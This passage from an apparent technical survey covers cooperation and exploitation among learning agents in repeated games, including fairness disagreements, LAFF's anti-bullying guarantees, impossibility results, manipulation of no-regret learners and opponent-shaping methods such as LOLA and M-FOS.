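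Suppose player 1's agent is built to reach payoffs of (4, 1) and player 2's agent is built to reach (2, 2). If player 2's agent earned more than 1 against player 1's agent, player 1's agent would be exploitable, because the partner it was built for earns 1 and could gain by copying player 2's agent. By the same reasoning, player 2's agent would be exploitable if player 1's agent earned more than 2. If neither agent is exploitable, player 1 therefore earns at most 2 and player 2 at most 1. Reliable messages between the agents don't raise these limits, which depend on what each could gain and not on what each knows.

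The proof establishes a real loss, since a coin toss would give both players more, but it still allows payoffs well above zero. The players could earn 2 and 1 by tossing a coin in two thirds of rounds and mismatching on purpose in the rest. Firm agents earn nothing when they ignore the disagreement, and they can do about as badly when they punish it forever. Stastny and colleagues show that some unexploitable agents end up in permanent mutual punishment, but others need not.

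### Ways to make disagreement cheaper

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an agent should accept less than its fair share only if its partner also gets less than the agent considers fair. Suppose the agent thinks payoffs of (12, 12) are fair and its partner thinks (11, 13) is fair. The agent refuses (11, 13), because accepting it would reward partners for adopting self-serving standards. It can accept (10, 11), because the partner gets less than the 12 it could have had by agreeing to (12, 12).

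A reply to the post suggests giving each player what the other considers that player's fair share. In the coordination game, player 2 thinks player 1 should get 2, and player 1 thinks player 2 should get 1, so the payoffs would be (2, 1), which is the limit in the proof. Another commenter objects that a player's own payoff then doesn't depend on how well it treats its partner, so it could hurt the partner without losing anything itself. Yudkowsky's version avoids this by lowering the partner's payoff a little with each step away from the agent's standard, as in the series (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The drawback is that two agents that honestly disagree get a slightly worse result.

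DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, reach the same point by a different method. In their setting, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code. A program can be firm by default but still renegotiate. It computes how the two defaults would play against each other, and if they would clash, it switches to a better outcome, provided the other program picks the same one. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that every player should be willing to renegotiate at least up to the point where each player gets its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. In the coordination game, those payoffs are again 2 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. The proof assumes that players don't expect others to punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

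This safety net also removes the designers' reason to choose flexible agents. If two firm agents get (2, 1) instead of (0, 0), a firm agent never does worse than a flexible one and sometimes does better. Both designers may as well choose firm agents, but they then get 2 and 1, less than the 2.67 and 1.33 they averaged when two firm agents got nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out, because it takes each player's beliefs about the other's program as given. Yudkowsky's small penalties would restore only a small reason to choose flexible agents.

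An agent can also limit which standards it accepts. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with two efficient outcomes, (15, 10) and (1, 11). No standard that treats the players alike would favor (1, 11), so a flexible agent can safely refuse it. *Cooperative Oracles*, which formalizes Yudkowsky's idea, similarly gives each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't count itself as exploited. Such limits cap the loss, but they don't help in the coordination game, where each player can justify the outcome it wants with a respectable principle.

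Costly signals have a similar problem as a way for an agent to prove that it holds its standard sincerely and isn't just bargaining. If player 1 convinces a flexible partner, it gains 1 per round whether or not it is sincere. A signal that lowers the sender's payoff enough to deter pretenders would therefore use up a sincere agent's gain too, unless it lowers a pretender's payoff more.

Stastny and colleagues suggest that future agents could deliberate together about which principles to use. The limit of (2, 1) applies to agents that stay firm, so deliberation would have to change their standards to overcome it. Evidence from language models is mixed. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) identifies several reasons why negotiations between these models fail, including anchoring and perfunctory appeals to fairness. Yet when the goals conflicted most, every pair of different models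 did better than the stronger of the two did with a copy of itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini, for example, reached 79.8% joint efficiency. Separate training therefore doesn't always make bargaining harder, at least for agents that can talk.

### Retaliating without seeing the partner's reward

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat has to know its partner's rewards to calculate the debit. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, presented an agent that uses only its own. It learns a Q-function, an estimate of the long-run reward it will get from each pair of actions, and a model that predicts how the partner will respond to each action. It then evaluates its options with the roles reversed. Leaving out the state of the game, its cooperative policy maximizes

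$$Q^C(a_i, a_j) = Q(a_i, a_j) + \alpha\, Q(\hat{a}_j, a_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the agent's action, $a_j$ is the partner's and $\hat{a}_j$ is the response the agent predicts. The last term is what the agent would earn in its partner's place. The weight α sets how much that counts, and is unrelated to the α that sets the length of punishment above. Changing the plus sign to a minus gives a policy that tries to hurt the partner.

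To choose between the two policies, the agent compares the value it gets from its partner's action with the value it would expect if the partner followed the agent's cooperative policy. It adds any shortfall to a running total that never drops below zero. When the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps, then goes back to cooperating.

Without this switch, the agent was easy to exploit. Morri and colleagues paired the agent with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that maximizes only its own reward. In a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, the purely cooperative agent received 0.7 and PPO received 3.7. With the switch, PPO learned to cooperate. The table gives the two players' combined reward. In the traveler's dilemma, both players do well if they both name high numbers, but each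 gains by slightly undercutting the other.

| Game | Best possible | Two PPO learners | PPO with a pretrained switching agent | PPO with a switching agent that is still learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

Retaliation helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a grid game where apples grow only if someone cleans a river. Cleaning earns no reward, and players can temporarily disable each other. Two PPO learners earned a combined 14. PPO earned 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the purely cooperative one, though results varied so much between runs that the ranking is uncertain. The switching agent tried to disable its partner about twice as often as the cooperative agent did, and a disabled partner can't clean.

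Morri and colleagues tested the switch only against PPO, which wasn't given the threshold. An adversary that knew the threshold could exploit the switch in two ways. First, it could take advantage of the randomness that learned policies usually keep. Suppose the agent's own cooperative policy defects in 1% of rounds. The agent then expects the same of its partner, and each cooperative move by the partner slightly reduces the running total. If one defection isn't enough to pass the threshold, the partner could defect in just under 1% of rounds and rarely trigger punishment. Second, the punishment has a fixed length, whereas approximate Markov tit-for-tat punishes large gains for longer. An adversary could therefore wait for an opportunity to gain more than it would lose during the punishment.

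The agent would also have trouble with an honest disagreement about what is fair. Morri and colleagues tested games with unequal payoffs, but the players in all of them agreed on which outcome was cooperative. In the coordination game, player 1 would use its own payoffs for its partner and value B at 4 for each of them. Player 2 would do the same and value S at 2 for each and B at only 1. If each player gave equal weight to its own position and its partner's, the formula would make player 1's cooperative policy B and player 2's S. Each agent would then record the other's choice as a shortfall and retaliate.

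## Learning algorithms with proofs against bullying

Many learning algorithms, like flexible agents, reward a partner for being firm. They look for the best reply to whatever their partner does, so a partner can profit by sticking to behavior whose best reply is to concede.

### Leading and following

An expert algorithm has several strategies, called "experts", and chooses among them during the game. Some experts lead by sticking to a plan, such as taking turns, and punishing departures from it, so that a partner who learns will find it best to go along. Others follow by learning how the partner behaves and playing the best reply.

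Jacob Crandall's S++ uses both kinds, trying to lead but switching to following when that earns more. DiGiovanni and Tewari describe its results as strong, and chose it as a rival for their own algorithm partly because it had done well in an earlier tournament of repeated games.

Researchers usually judge such algorithms by their regret, which is how much more the agent would have earned with its best expert. The standard version, external regret, takes the partner's moves as fixed. Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, shows that this can be misleading. The example is 20 rounds against tit-for-tat in a prisoner's dilemma that pays 0.6 each for mutual cooperation, 0.2 each for mutual defection, and 1 and 0 when one player defects alone. Constant cooperation earns 0.6 per round and constant defection earns 0.24. Yet defection has no external regret, while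 cooperation has a regret of 0.4 per round, because defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned 1.

Crandall's alternative measure, disappointment, takes into account how the partner responds. By this measure, cooperation scores 0 and defection scores 0.36. But Crandall shows that no algorithm can guarantee zero disappointment against an unknown partner.

Even disappointment takes the partner's strategy as given, and a partner may have chosen that strategy because it knew how the agent would reply. DiGiovanni and Tewari illustrate the problem with the game of Chicken, where each player can yield or insist:

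| | Column yields | Column insists |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| **Row insists** | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

If Column always insists, Row's best reply is to yield, which earns it 0.25 instead of 0. Row then has no regret or disappointment, and Column earns 1 per round. If they took turns insisting, each would average 0.625. Row suffers a relative loss but no absolute one, because it still earns its security value of 0.25. Column has an incentive to exploit Row, since bullying earns it 0.375 more per round than taking turns. S++ can be bullied in the same way because one of its experts is a follower.

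### A fair share that an agent can enforce

DiGiovanni and Tewari's algorithm, LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly), needs a definition of a fair outcome. It uses the egalitarian bargaining solution, which makes the smaller of the two players' gains over their security values as large as possible:

$$\max_{(u_1,u_2)}\ \min\{u_1-\mu_1,\ u_2-\mu_2\}$$

Here $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the players' average payoffs and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are their security values. The players can reach averages between the payoffs in the table by choosing their moves with a public coin toss. In Chicken, the solution is to toss a fair coin to decide who insists, which gives each player 0.625. In the donation game, the solution is mutual cooperation.

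An agent can lead its partner to this outcome only if departing from it doesn't pay. DiGiovanni and Tewari call an outcome enforceable if

$$K u_2 \ \ge\ K\mu_2 + r + \varepsilon$$

where K is the number of past rounds the players remember, r is the most the partner can gain from a single deviation, and ε is a safety margin above zero. The left side is what the partner earns by going along for K rounds. The right side is what it earns if it deviates once and the agent then holds it to its security value for K rounds.

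In the donation game, $u_2$ is 1, $\mu_2$ is 0, and defecting on a cooperator gains 1, so the condition becomes K ≥ 1 + ε. One round of punishment only cancels the gain, and two rounds leave the partner worse off by 1. If cooperating gave the partner 1.25 instead of 2, mutual cooperation would be worth only 0.25 per round, and the agent would need at least five rounds of punishment.

This count is conservative. LAFF resumes cooperation only if its partner follows the plan throughout the punishment, which means cooperating while LAFF defects, much as a contrite player does. With a two-round punishment, a partner that defects once and then cooperates through the punishment earns 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 over three rounds, compared with 3 for cooperating throughout. With a one-round punishment, the rule is tit-for-tat, which already deters defection in this game.

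Chicken needs no extra punishment if ε is at most 0.25. A player who insists when the coin flip assigns it to yield gets 0 instead of 0.25, because its partner is also insisting.

An agent that always played this way would already give bullies nothing to gain, but it would miss opportunities, such as learning to accept a better offer from a generous partner. LAFF is designed to take such offers without becoming vulnerable to bullies.

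### How LAFF chooses its experts

LAFF has a target for each kind of opponent:

| Opponent | How it plays | LAFF's target | Target in Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded memory | Follows a fixed rule based on the last K rounds, with some chance of every action | The most that any strategy could earn against that rule | Depends on the rule |
| Unconditional follower | Learns the best reply once LAFF's play settles | The best outcome for LAFF that it can enforce | 1 |
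| Conditional follower | Does the same, but only if it gets its egalitarian share | LAFF's egalitarian share | 0.625 |
| Adversarial | Plays in any way, and may react to LAFF's strategy | LAFF's security value | 0.25 |

LAFF doesn't know which opponent it faces, so it works through its experts from the most ambitious to the safest:

1. A follower that has to earn the best enforceable outcome.
2. A bully that insists on the best enforceable outcome.
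3. The follower again, which now has to earn only LAFF's egalitarian share.
4. An egalitarian leader that offers the egalitarian outcome and punishes departures from it.
5. The follower once more, which now has to earn only the security value.
6. A cautious player that uses the strategy guaranteeing the security value.

At regular intervals, LAFF compares the current expert's average payoff with its target. If the payoff falls short by more than an allowance for chance and learning time, LAFF moves to the next expert. The allowance shrinks as the expert gathers more evidence.

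Two of the experts also check for exploitation. If LAFF's average payoff is below a fairness threshold V, again after an allowance for learning, the follower stops giving the best reply and plays like the egalitarian leader instead. Under the cautious player, if the opponent's average payoff is more than roughly its egalitarian share, LAFF plays like the egalitarian leader for the rest of the game.

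LAFF tries to bully its partner before it offers a fair deal. In DiGiovanni and Tewari's experiments, it averaged 0.87 against Q-learning, which averaged about 0.69. LAFF is only half of an adaptive fairness strategy, because it retaliates when it is behind but doesn't give way when it is ahead of a partner that accepts less.

### What the theorem guarantees

DiGiovanni and Tewari prove a two-part theorem. Both parts hold with high probability, assuming that the players know all the payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1, and can use public random signals.

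The first part bounds LAFF's own regret, which is the gap between its total payoff over T rounds and T times its target. This regret grows no faster than about $T^{2/3}$, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. The bound holds against both kinds of follower. It holds against bounded-memory opponents only if the best reply to them earns LAFF at least V, and against adversarial opponents only if they would earn clearly less than their egalitarian share when LAFF plays safe.

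The second part concerns the opponent's incentive, and requires that some egalitarian outcome be enforceable. It covers any bounded-memory opponent that would earn more than its egalitarian share if LAFF played safe, and against which even the best reply leaves LAFF below V by more than a set margin. DiGiovanni and Tewari call LAFF non-exploitable because such an opponent has linear regret relative to any payoff above its egalitarian share. Its average falls short of every such payoff by an amount that doesn't shrink with time, so it can't profit from bullying in the long run.

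The proof checks each expert that LAFF might settle on:

- If LAFF settles on the follower, the test of its own payoff detects the exploitation early enough to leave most of the game. LAFF then plays like the egalitarian leader, against which the opponent's average can exceed its egalitarian share only by an amount that shrinks roughly with the square root of time.
- If LAFF settles on the egalitarian leader, the same limit applies from the start.
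- If it settles on the bully, the opponent gets no more than its egalitarian share, because the bully's outcome is at least as good for LAFF and the egalitarian outcome leaves no room for both players to gain.
- If it settles on the cautious player, the test of the opponent's payoff detects the exploitation.

### What a bully can still do

The guarantee removes the opponent's incentive to cause losses, but the opponent can still cause them. Suppose Column always insists in Chicken, whatever it earns. A calculation from LAFF's published rules, with ε at most 0.25, shows that LAFF works through its experts until it reaches the cautious one, which yields. Column then earns 1, well above its egalitarian share, so LAFF switches permanently to egalitarian play, insisting in half of the rounds and yielding in the other half.

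| Row's response to a partner that always insists | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 0.25 | 1 |
| LAFF's egalitarian play | 0.125 | 0.5 |

Column earns less by bullying than the 0.625 it would get by taking turns. But LAFF suffers a relative loss, and an absolute one too, since it could guarantee itself 0.25 by yielding. It also has linear regret because it gets 0.125 less per round than its best reply would, so the first part of the theorem has to exclude such opponents.

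An adversary that wants to do harm gives up 0.125 per round here and lowers LAFF's payoff by 0.5. LAFF therefore loses four units for each unit the adversary gives up, the same ratio as for generous tit-for-tat when it forgives a third of defections. LAFF's protection depends on either the opponent or the designer who chooses which program to deploy responding to the incentive.

A bully that leaves early is also hard to deter. LAFF's allowance for learning is large at first, because it comes from a general bound on how slowly Q-learning can learn. By this formula, if the players remember one round and the chance of error is 5%, Column could hold LAFF at 0.25 for around 60,000 rounds before the test detects it. This estimate leaves out constant factors, and for their experiments DiGiovanni and Tewari tuned the tests that decide when LAFF changes experts. But they acknowledge that the margin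 in the guarantee is small only when games are long enough.

The second part of the theorem covers only opponents that follow a fixed rule. It doesn't cover an opponent that studies LAFF's schedule and changes its behavior as LAFF moves from one expert to the next, or one that keeps LAFF just below V, within the margin.

Finally, LAFF uses only one standard of fairness, so it can wrongly classify an honest disagreement as bullying. In the coordination game from the previous section, the egalitarian solution gives player 1 about 2.44 and player 2 about 1.78. If LAFF played as player 1 with V set to its egalitarian share, it would treat a partner that insisted on 2 each as an exploiter.

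### How LAFF did in experiments

DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF in 11 two-player games, with 50 trials of 200,000 rounds each. They set V to LAFF's egalitarian share. The other programs included S++, Q-learning, a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, and Bully, which commits to the enforceable outcome that is best for itself. The table averages their published results over both player roles.

| Program | Payoff against its own copy | Payoff against Bully | Bully's payoff |
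|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| S++ | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Forgiving tit-for-tat | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| LAFF | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

Bully earned more against Q-learning and S++ than those programs earned against their own copies. It earned much less against LAFF, but LAFF also earned less than the programs that gave in. Forgiving tit-for-tat also reduced Bully's earnings somewhat, and gave up less of its own earnings than LAFF did.

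Among these eight programs, the best reply to LAFF was LAFF itself, so two users who both chose it would have no reason to switch. The margin was small in one role, where LAFF earned 0.77 against itself, compared with 0.76 for another learner, M-Qubed. The pairing of Bully with Q-learning was also stable. A user who expects the other to deploy a follower has reason to deploy a bully, but if both users do so, they average only 0.46.

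In a simulated population where programs spread according to their payoffs, LAFF took over the whole population on average across 1,000 runs. DiGiovanni and Tewari scored each program by its average payoff in whichever of the two roles earned it less, which favors programs that treat their own copies evenly.

LAFF's average regret usually disappeared, but in three games it persisted against both an unconditional follower and a bounded-memory partner that wasn't exploiting LAFF. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that the thresholds for changing experts were hard to set. In another game, Manipulator, an older algorithm that starts by leading, tried to exploit LAFF. LAFF detected the attempt and punished Manipulator, giving up its own security value to do so. None of the rivals was designed specifically to exploit LAFF.

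More recent evaluations can still leave out the partner's incentives. Pedersen and Crandall, in *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems*, score each agent's payoffs with cooperative and uncooperative partners separately, then rate the agent by the lower score. This rating penalizes an agent that can only cooperate or only compete. But it measures only what the agent earns, so it doesn't show whether a partner would gain by becoming a bully.

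### Partners that no algorithm can learn to cooperate with

LAFF's guarantees depend on restricting the opponents it may face, and some restriction is unavoidable. In an example cited by DiGiovanni and Tewari, an agent playing the prisoner's dilemma may face an unconditional cooperator or a grim trigger, which stops cooperating for good after any defection. The agent does best by defecting against the first and cooperating with the second. But it can tell them apart only by defecting, after which a grim trigger will never cooperate again.

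Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that an agent can't always succeed even with more forgiving partners. With these partners, an agent that commits to one of its experts eventually gets the same average payoff whatever it did before, but there is no limit on how long this can take.

Their proof uses a game where two players each choose one of N actions and earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The agent's experts each repeat a single action. Loftin and Oliehoek build a partner that knows the agent's algorithm, and they consider two kinds of agent:

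- **The agent eventually settles on one action.** The partner plays at random until the agent has almost certainly settled. From then on, it matches only the action the agent was least likely to choose and plays at random against the others. The agent usually settles on a wrong action and averages 1/N, when it could have had 1.
- **The agent never stops exploring.** The partner predicts when the agent will next change its action, and plays at random until after that point. It would match the agent if the agent stayed longer, but the agent almost never does. Again the agent averages about 1/N, though any of its actions would have earned 1 if it had been patient.

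An agent can also choose at random whether to settle or keep exploring, but combining the two partners still gives an average loss of almost $\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{N-2}{N}\right)^2$ compared with the best expert. This loss is about 0.06 with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions grows.

This partner doesn't profit from the agent. When the players share a goal, it loses as much as the agent does, so the result is about failed cooperation rather than exploitation. The partner may also be impossible to build, because if the agent might either settle or keep exploring, predicting its next change can require a computation that never ends. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm could succeed with every computable partner of this kind.

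The result doesn't contradict LAFF's guarantee, because that guarantee is weaker. Against a follower, it assumes a limit on how long the follower takes to adapt after LAFF's play settles. The limit can grow in proportion to the time LAFF spent on other things, which allows for slow learners, but Loftin and Oliehoek's partner has no such limit. If a partner always waited slightly longer than LAFF does, LAFF could drop an expert just before that expert began to earn good rewards. Against an opponent outside its other classes, LAFF targets only its security value, which is 1/N in the matching game.

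Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming instead that partners adapt only when they have a reason to. For example, a partner might use the simplest strategy that is a best reply to what it believes about the agent. This assumption would exclude partners that delay cooperation just to defeat a learning algorithm, but also adversaries that want only to do harm.

### Protecting an algorithm from any deviation

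LAFF's incentive guarantee covers only opponents with fixed rules. Bajaj, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games*, allow a deviating player to use any strategy. They measure how much one of two players using the same algorithm could gain by switching to something else. Their rationality ratio is the highest payoff a player can get by deviating, divided by its payoff from staying with the algorithm. A ratio of 1 means that no deviation would increase the player's payoff.

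They prove that the ratio has no upper limit for two classic algorithms, fictitious play and regret matching. Fictitious play gives the best reply to how often the partner has used each action so far. Their example for fictitious play includes these payoffs, where c can be as large as one likes:

| | Player 2 chooses X | Player 2 chooses Z |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 chooses A** | 6, 10 | 8, 2 |
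| **Player 1 chooses B** | 4, 1 | 9, 10(c + 1) |

A third action for player 2 ensures that two players using fictitious play end up at A and X, where player 2 earns 10. If player 2 commits to Z instead, player 1 learns to choose B, and player 2 earns c + 1 times as much. This is the same kind of commitment as bullying in Chicken, but here player 1 also gains, earning 9 instead of 6. A high rationality ratio therefore shows an incentive to manipulate the learner, but the manipulation may not hurt the learner.

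To prevent bullying, Bajaj and colleagues add a punishment to the two algorithms. The modified algorithms first explore the payoffs in a fixed order, so that any departure from the order is visible. They then play as usual while checking that the partner's moves are what the same algorithm would produce. If they detect a deviation, they hold the partner to the lowest payoff they can for the rest of the game. The partner then gains nothing by deviating, provided that the punishment leaves it no better off than following the algorithm would have. For regret matching, which chooses its moves at random, the check is statistical and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

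This guarantee covers far more kinds of deviation than LAFF's, but it holds only between copies of the same algorithm. The algorithm would punish a partner that used tit-for-tat or LAFF just as it punishes a bully, and the version based on fictitious play would punish a single mistaken move forever. The guarantee also doesn't make the outcome fair or efficient. In the donation game, two players using fictitious play learn to defect, and the added punishment protects mutual defection, where both earn nothing and neither can gain by deviating.

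The players must also see each other's payoffs. If they see only each other's moves, Bajaj and colleagues prove that in some classes of games every algorithm has an unlimited rationality ratio. LAFF requires even more information, because it must be given all the payoffs before the game starts.

*Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) proves that an efficient learner that no partner could manipulate in any game could also be used to approximate Nash equilibria in two-player games efficiently. Computer scientists widely believe that this problem has no efficient solution, so such an efficient learner probably doesn't exist.

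### Low regret against partners that respond

Liu and colleagues instead improve the measure of regret. Their measure, repeated policy regret, compares the agent's results with those of the best strategy it could have used from the start, allowing for how its partner would have responded. It extends the idea behind Crandall's disappointment to comparison strategies that can change during the game. Two tit-for-tat players have high external regret, because each could have defected on the other's cooperative moves, but their repeated policy regret per round goes to zero.

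Without restrictions on the players, the impossibility that Loftin and Oliehoek found also applies to this measure. Liu and colleagues prove that regret per round can't go to zero in general unless the comparison strategies change slowly and the effect of past rounds on both those strategies and the partner gradually fades. Limiting memory to a few rounds isn't enough. A grim trigger, for instance, can work with one round of memory by defecting whenever either player defected in the last round. After one defection, its own defections keep it defecting forever. LAFF's definition of a bounded-memory opponent rules out this strategy by requiring that the opponent have some chance of taking each action after every history.

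Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of past rounds to fade exponentially, at a rate set by γ. For the simplest of their practical methods, which considers changing the strategy in one round at a time, γ can be at most 1/8 with two players. The learner's chance of cooperating after any history must then be at least 7/8 of its chance after any other. A defection can therefore lower its chance of cooperating in the next round by at most 12.5 percentage points, while deterring a defector in the donation game takes a drop of 50 points. Liu and colleagues report more cooperative outcomes in games such as the stag hunt, where a player already wants to cooperate if the other does.

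Low repeated policy regret also gives no protection against a bully. If Column always insists in Chicken whatever Row does, Row minimizes this regret by always yielding, which is what Column wants. To deter a bully that chooses its strategy in advance, an agent has to be willing to do worse than its best reply once the bully has committed. LAFF does this, and loses 0.125 per round in Chicken whenever the threat fails to deter the bully.

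## Selfish agents that steer another agent's learning

A bully commits to one strategy and waits for its partner to give in. An adversary that knows how its partner learns can instead vary its own play so that the partner learns to act in the adversary's interest. Researchers call this opponent shaping, and they call an agent that does it a shaper.

### How far an adversary can push a no-regret learner

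The usual benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is the most a leader can earn by announcing a strategy that it can't change, if its partner then plays the best reply. In the game of Chicken from the previous section, this value is 1, which the leader gets by always insisting.

A no-regret learner does about as well in the long run as if it had played its best single action throughout. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) shows that an adversary can earn almost its Stackelberg value per round against such a learner, if each of the learner's actions is sometimes worth playing. The adversary plays the Stackelberg leader's strategy, adjusted slightly so that the learner has only one best reply, and the learner settles on that reply.

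The adversary can't do better than its Stackelberg value if the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, if the learner has only two actions, or if the learner has no swap regret. No swap regret is a stricter standard, met when the learner couldn't have earned more by replacing one of its actions with another every time it played that action.

Mean-based learners are easier to exploit. They play whichever action would have earned the most over all past rounds, and they include popular no-regret algorithms such as multiplicative weights. Deng and colleagues give an example, shown here with 0.01 standing for a very small payoff. The adversary's payoff comes first:

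| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adversary plays Top** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Adversary plays Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The adversary wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it committed to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner would switch to Mid. The best average it can get as a leader is 0, for example by playing Top and Bottom equally often.

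Now suppose the adversary plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500. In the first half, Left would earn the learner a total of 5, Right 0 and Mid −500, so the learner plays Left. After the switch, Left's total falls below Right's within six rounds. Mid would now earn the learner 1 per round, but making up its deficit takes the rest of the game, so the learner plays Right until the end. The adversary earns 2 in each round that the learner plays Right, and averages about 0.99 per round over the whole game.

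The learner earns about 0 in total, which is its security value, so it suffers no absolute loss. It also has no external regret, because no single action played throughout would have earned it more. But it would have earned almost 500 more by playing Mid every time it played Right, as a learner with no swap regret would have done.

Guarantees of this kind don't produce cooperation. In the donation game, a no-regret learner that chooses between single moves soon stops cooperating. After that, neither an adversary nor a fair partner earns anything from it.

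### Choosing an algorithm for an unknown partner

A learner often has to choose its algorithm without knowing what its partner wants. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) defines an algorithm as Pareto-optimal if no other does at least as well against every possible partner and clearly better against some. It assumes that the partner knows the algorithm and plans its best response over the whole game. Multiplicative weights and related algorithms are not Pareto-optimal in some games. Every algorithm with no swap regret is Pareto-optimal, and all such algorithms let the partner choose from the same set of long-run outcomes.

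Many other algorithms also pass, including some that a partner can manipulate. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite an auction in which the seller takes a standard no-regret bidder's entire gain, but also contract problems in which both sides earn more when the learner can be manipulated. A learner that rules out all manipulation can miss outcomes that benefit it. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (2024) gives an efficient way to construct the best algorithm for a learner whose main goal is a high payoff against the worst type of partner.

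Planning against a mean-based learner can be hard for the adversary, because it has to steer the running totals of all the learner's actions at once. Deng and colleagues left open how to find the best plan. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) links this kind of planning to Independent Set, a graph problem that computer scientists believe has no efficient general solution. In small games like the one above, however, a good plan is easy to find. An adversary that doesn't know the learner's payoffs also has to explore, and *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers learners that accept a limited amount of regret to resist this exploration.

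### Anticipating the partner's next step

Trained agents usually learn how to respond to a partner's moves, which gives a shaper more ways to influence them. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, an early method for steering such agents. An ordinary selfish learner changes its policy slightly in the direction that most increases its own payoff, treating its partner's policy as fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that its partner is about to make such a change, and updates its own policy to increase the payoff it will receive afterward.

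Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the numbers that define the two players' strategies, $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected payoffs, and δ and η the sizes of their learning steps. Player 1's update is

$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 + \delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$$

The first added term is the selfish learner's step. The second multiplies how much player 1 gains from a change in player 2's strategy by how much player 1 can influence that change.

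A simplified donation game shows the effect. Suppose player 2 cooperates in a share y of rounds, and player 1 cooperates with probability p after a cooperation and q after a defection. Apart from the common factor δ, LOLA changes player 1's two probabilities by

$$\Delta p = -y + 2\eta\,(2-p+q) \qquad\qquad \Delta q = -(1-y) - 2\eta\,(2-p+q)$$

The first, selfish part of each expression is never positive, because cooperating lowers player 1's payoff in that round. The second part raises p and lowers q, because both changes make cooperation more attractive to player 2. When player 2 mostly defects, y is small, so p rises while q falls. Player 1 moves towards tit-for-tat, and player 2 eventually gains by cooperating. As y grows, returning cooperation lowers player 1's payoff more, so player 1 may not always return it.

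Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of selfish agents and 50 pairs of LOLA agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The selfish pairs mostly learned to defect, while the LOLA pairs mostly learned tit-for-tat. A more elaborate version of LOLA, which anticipated that its partner was also using LOLA, earned nothing extra against LOLA. Foerster and colleagues took this as evidence that LOLA was hard to exploit.

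LOLA treats its partner as an ordinary selfish learner, even when the partner also uses LOLA. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) attributes some of LOLA's failures to this assumption, because each agent pushes ahead and expects the other to comply. *COLA* (2022) calls this behavior "arrogant". It is most harmful in a version of Chicken where a player who insists gets 1 if the other yields, and each player gets −100 if they crash. Two LOLA agents both learned to insist and averaged about −86 each.

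### Steering a whole course of learning

That Chicken result comes from *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), which introduced M-FOS. LOLA looks one learning step ahead, while M-FOS treats the partner's whole course of learning as a single long game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this game had 100 steps. At each step, M-FOS saw both players' latest strategies and chose its next one, and the partner updated its own. M-FOS learned by trial and error to maximize its total payoff over all 100 steps. It didn't need to know the partner's learning rule, but it did need to train against a partner that used it.

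Their prisoner's dilemma is the donation game with 2 subtracted from every payoff. The table adds the 2 back.

| First player | Second player | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner | Selfish learner | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LOLA | Selfish learner | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| LOLA | LOLA | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| M-FOS | Selfish learner | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | 1.27 | −0.09 |
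| M-FOS | M-FOS | 0.99 | 0.99 |

LOLA earned more than the selfish learner, but the selfish learner still did much better than it would have with a partner like itself. M-FOS left both its partners below their security value of 0. A zero-determinant extortioner can't do that to a selfish learner that has finished learning, because the learner can guarantee itself 0 by always defecting. M-FOS took advantage of the time its partner needed to adjust. It played tit-for-tat until the selfish learner was cooperating, then alternated between extortion and plain defection, so the learner was always responding to a strategy that M-FOS was about to drop.

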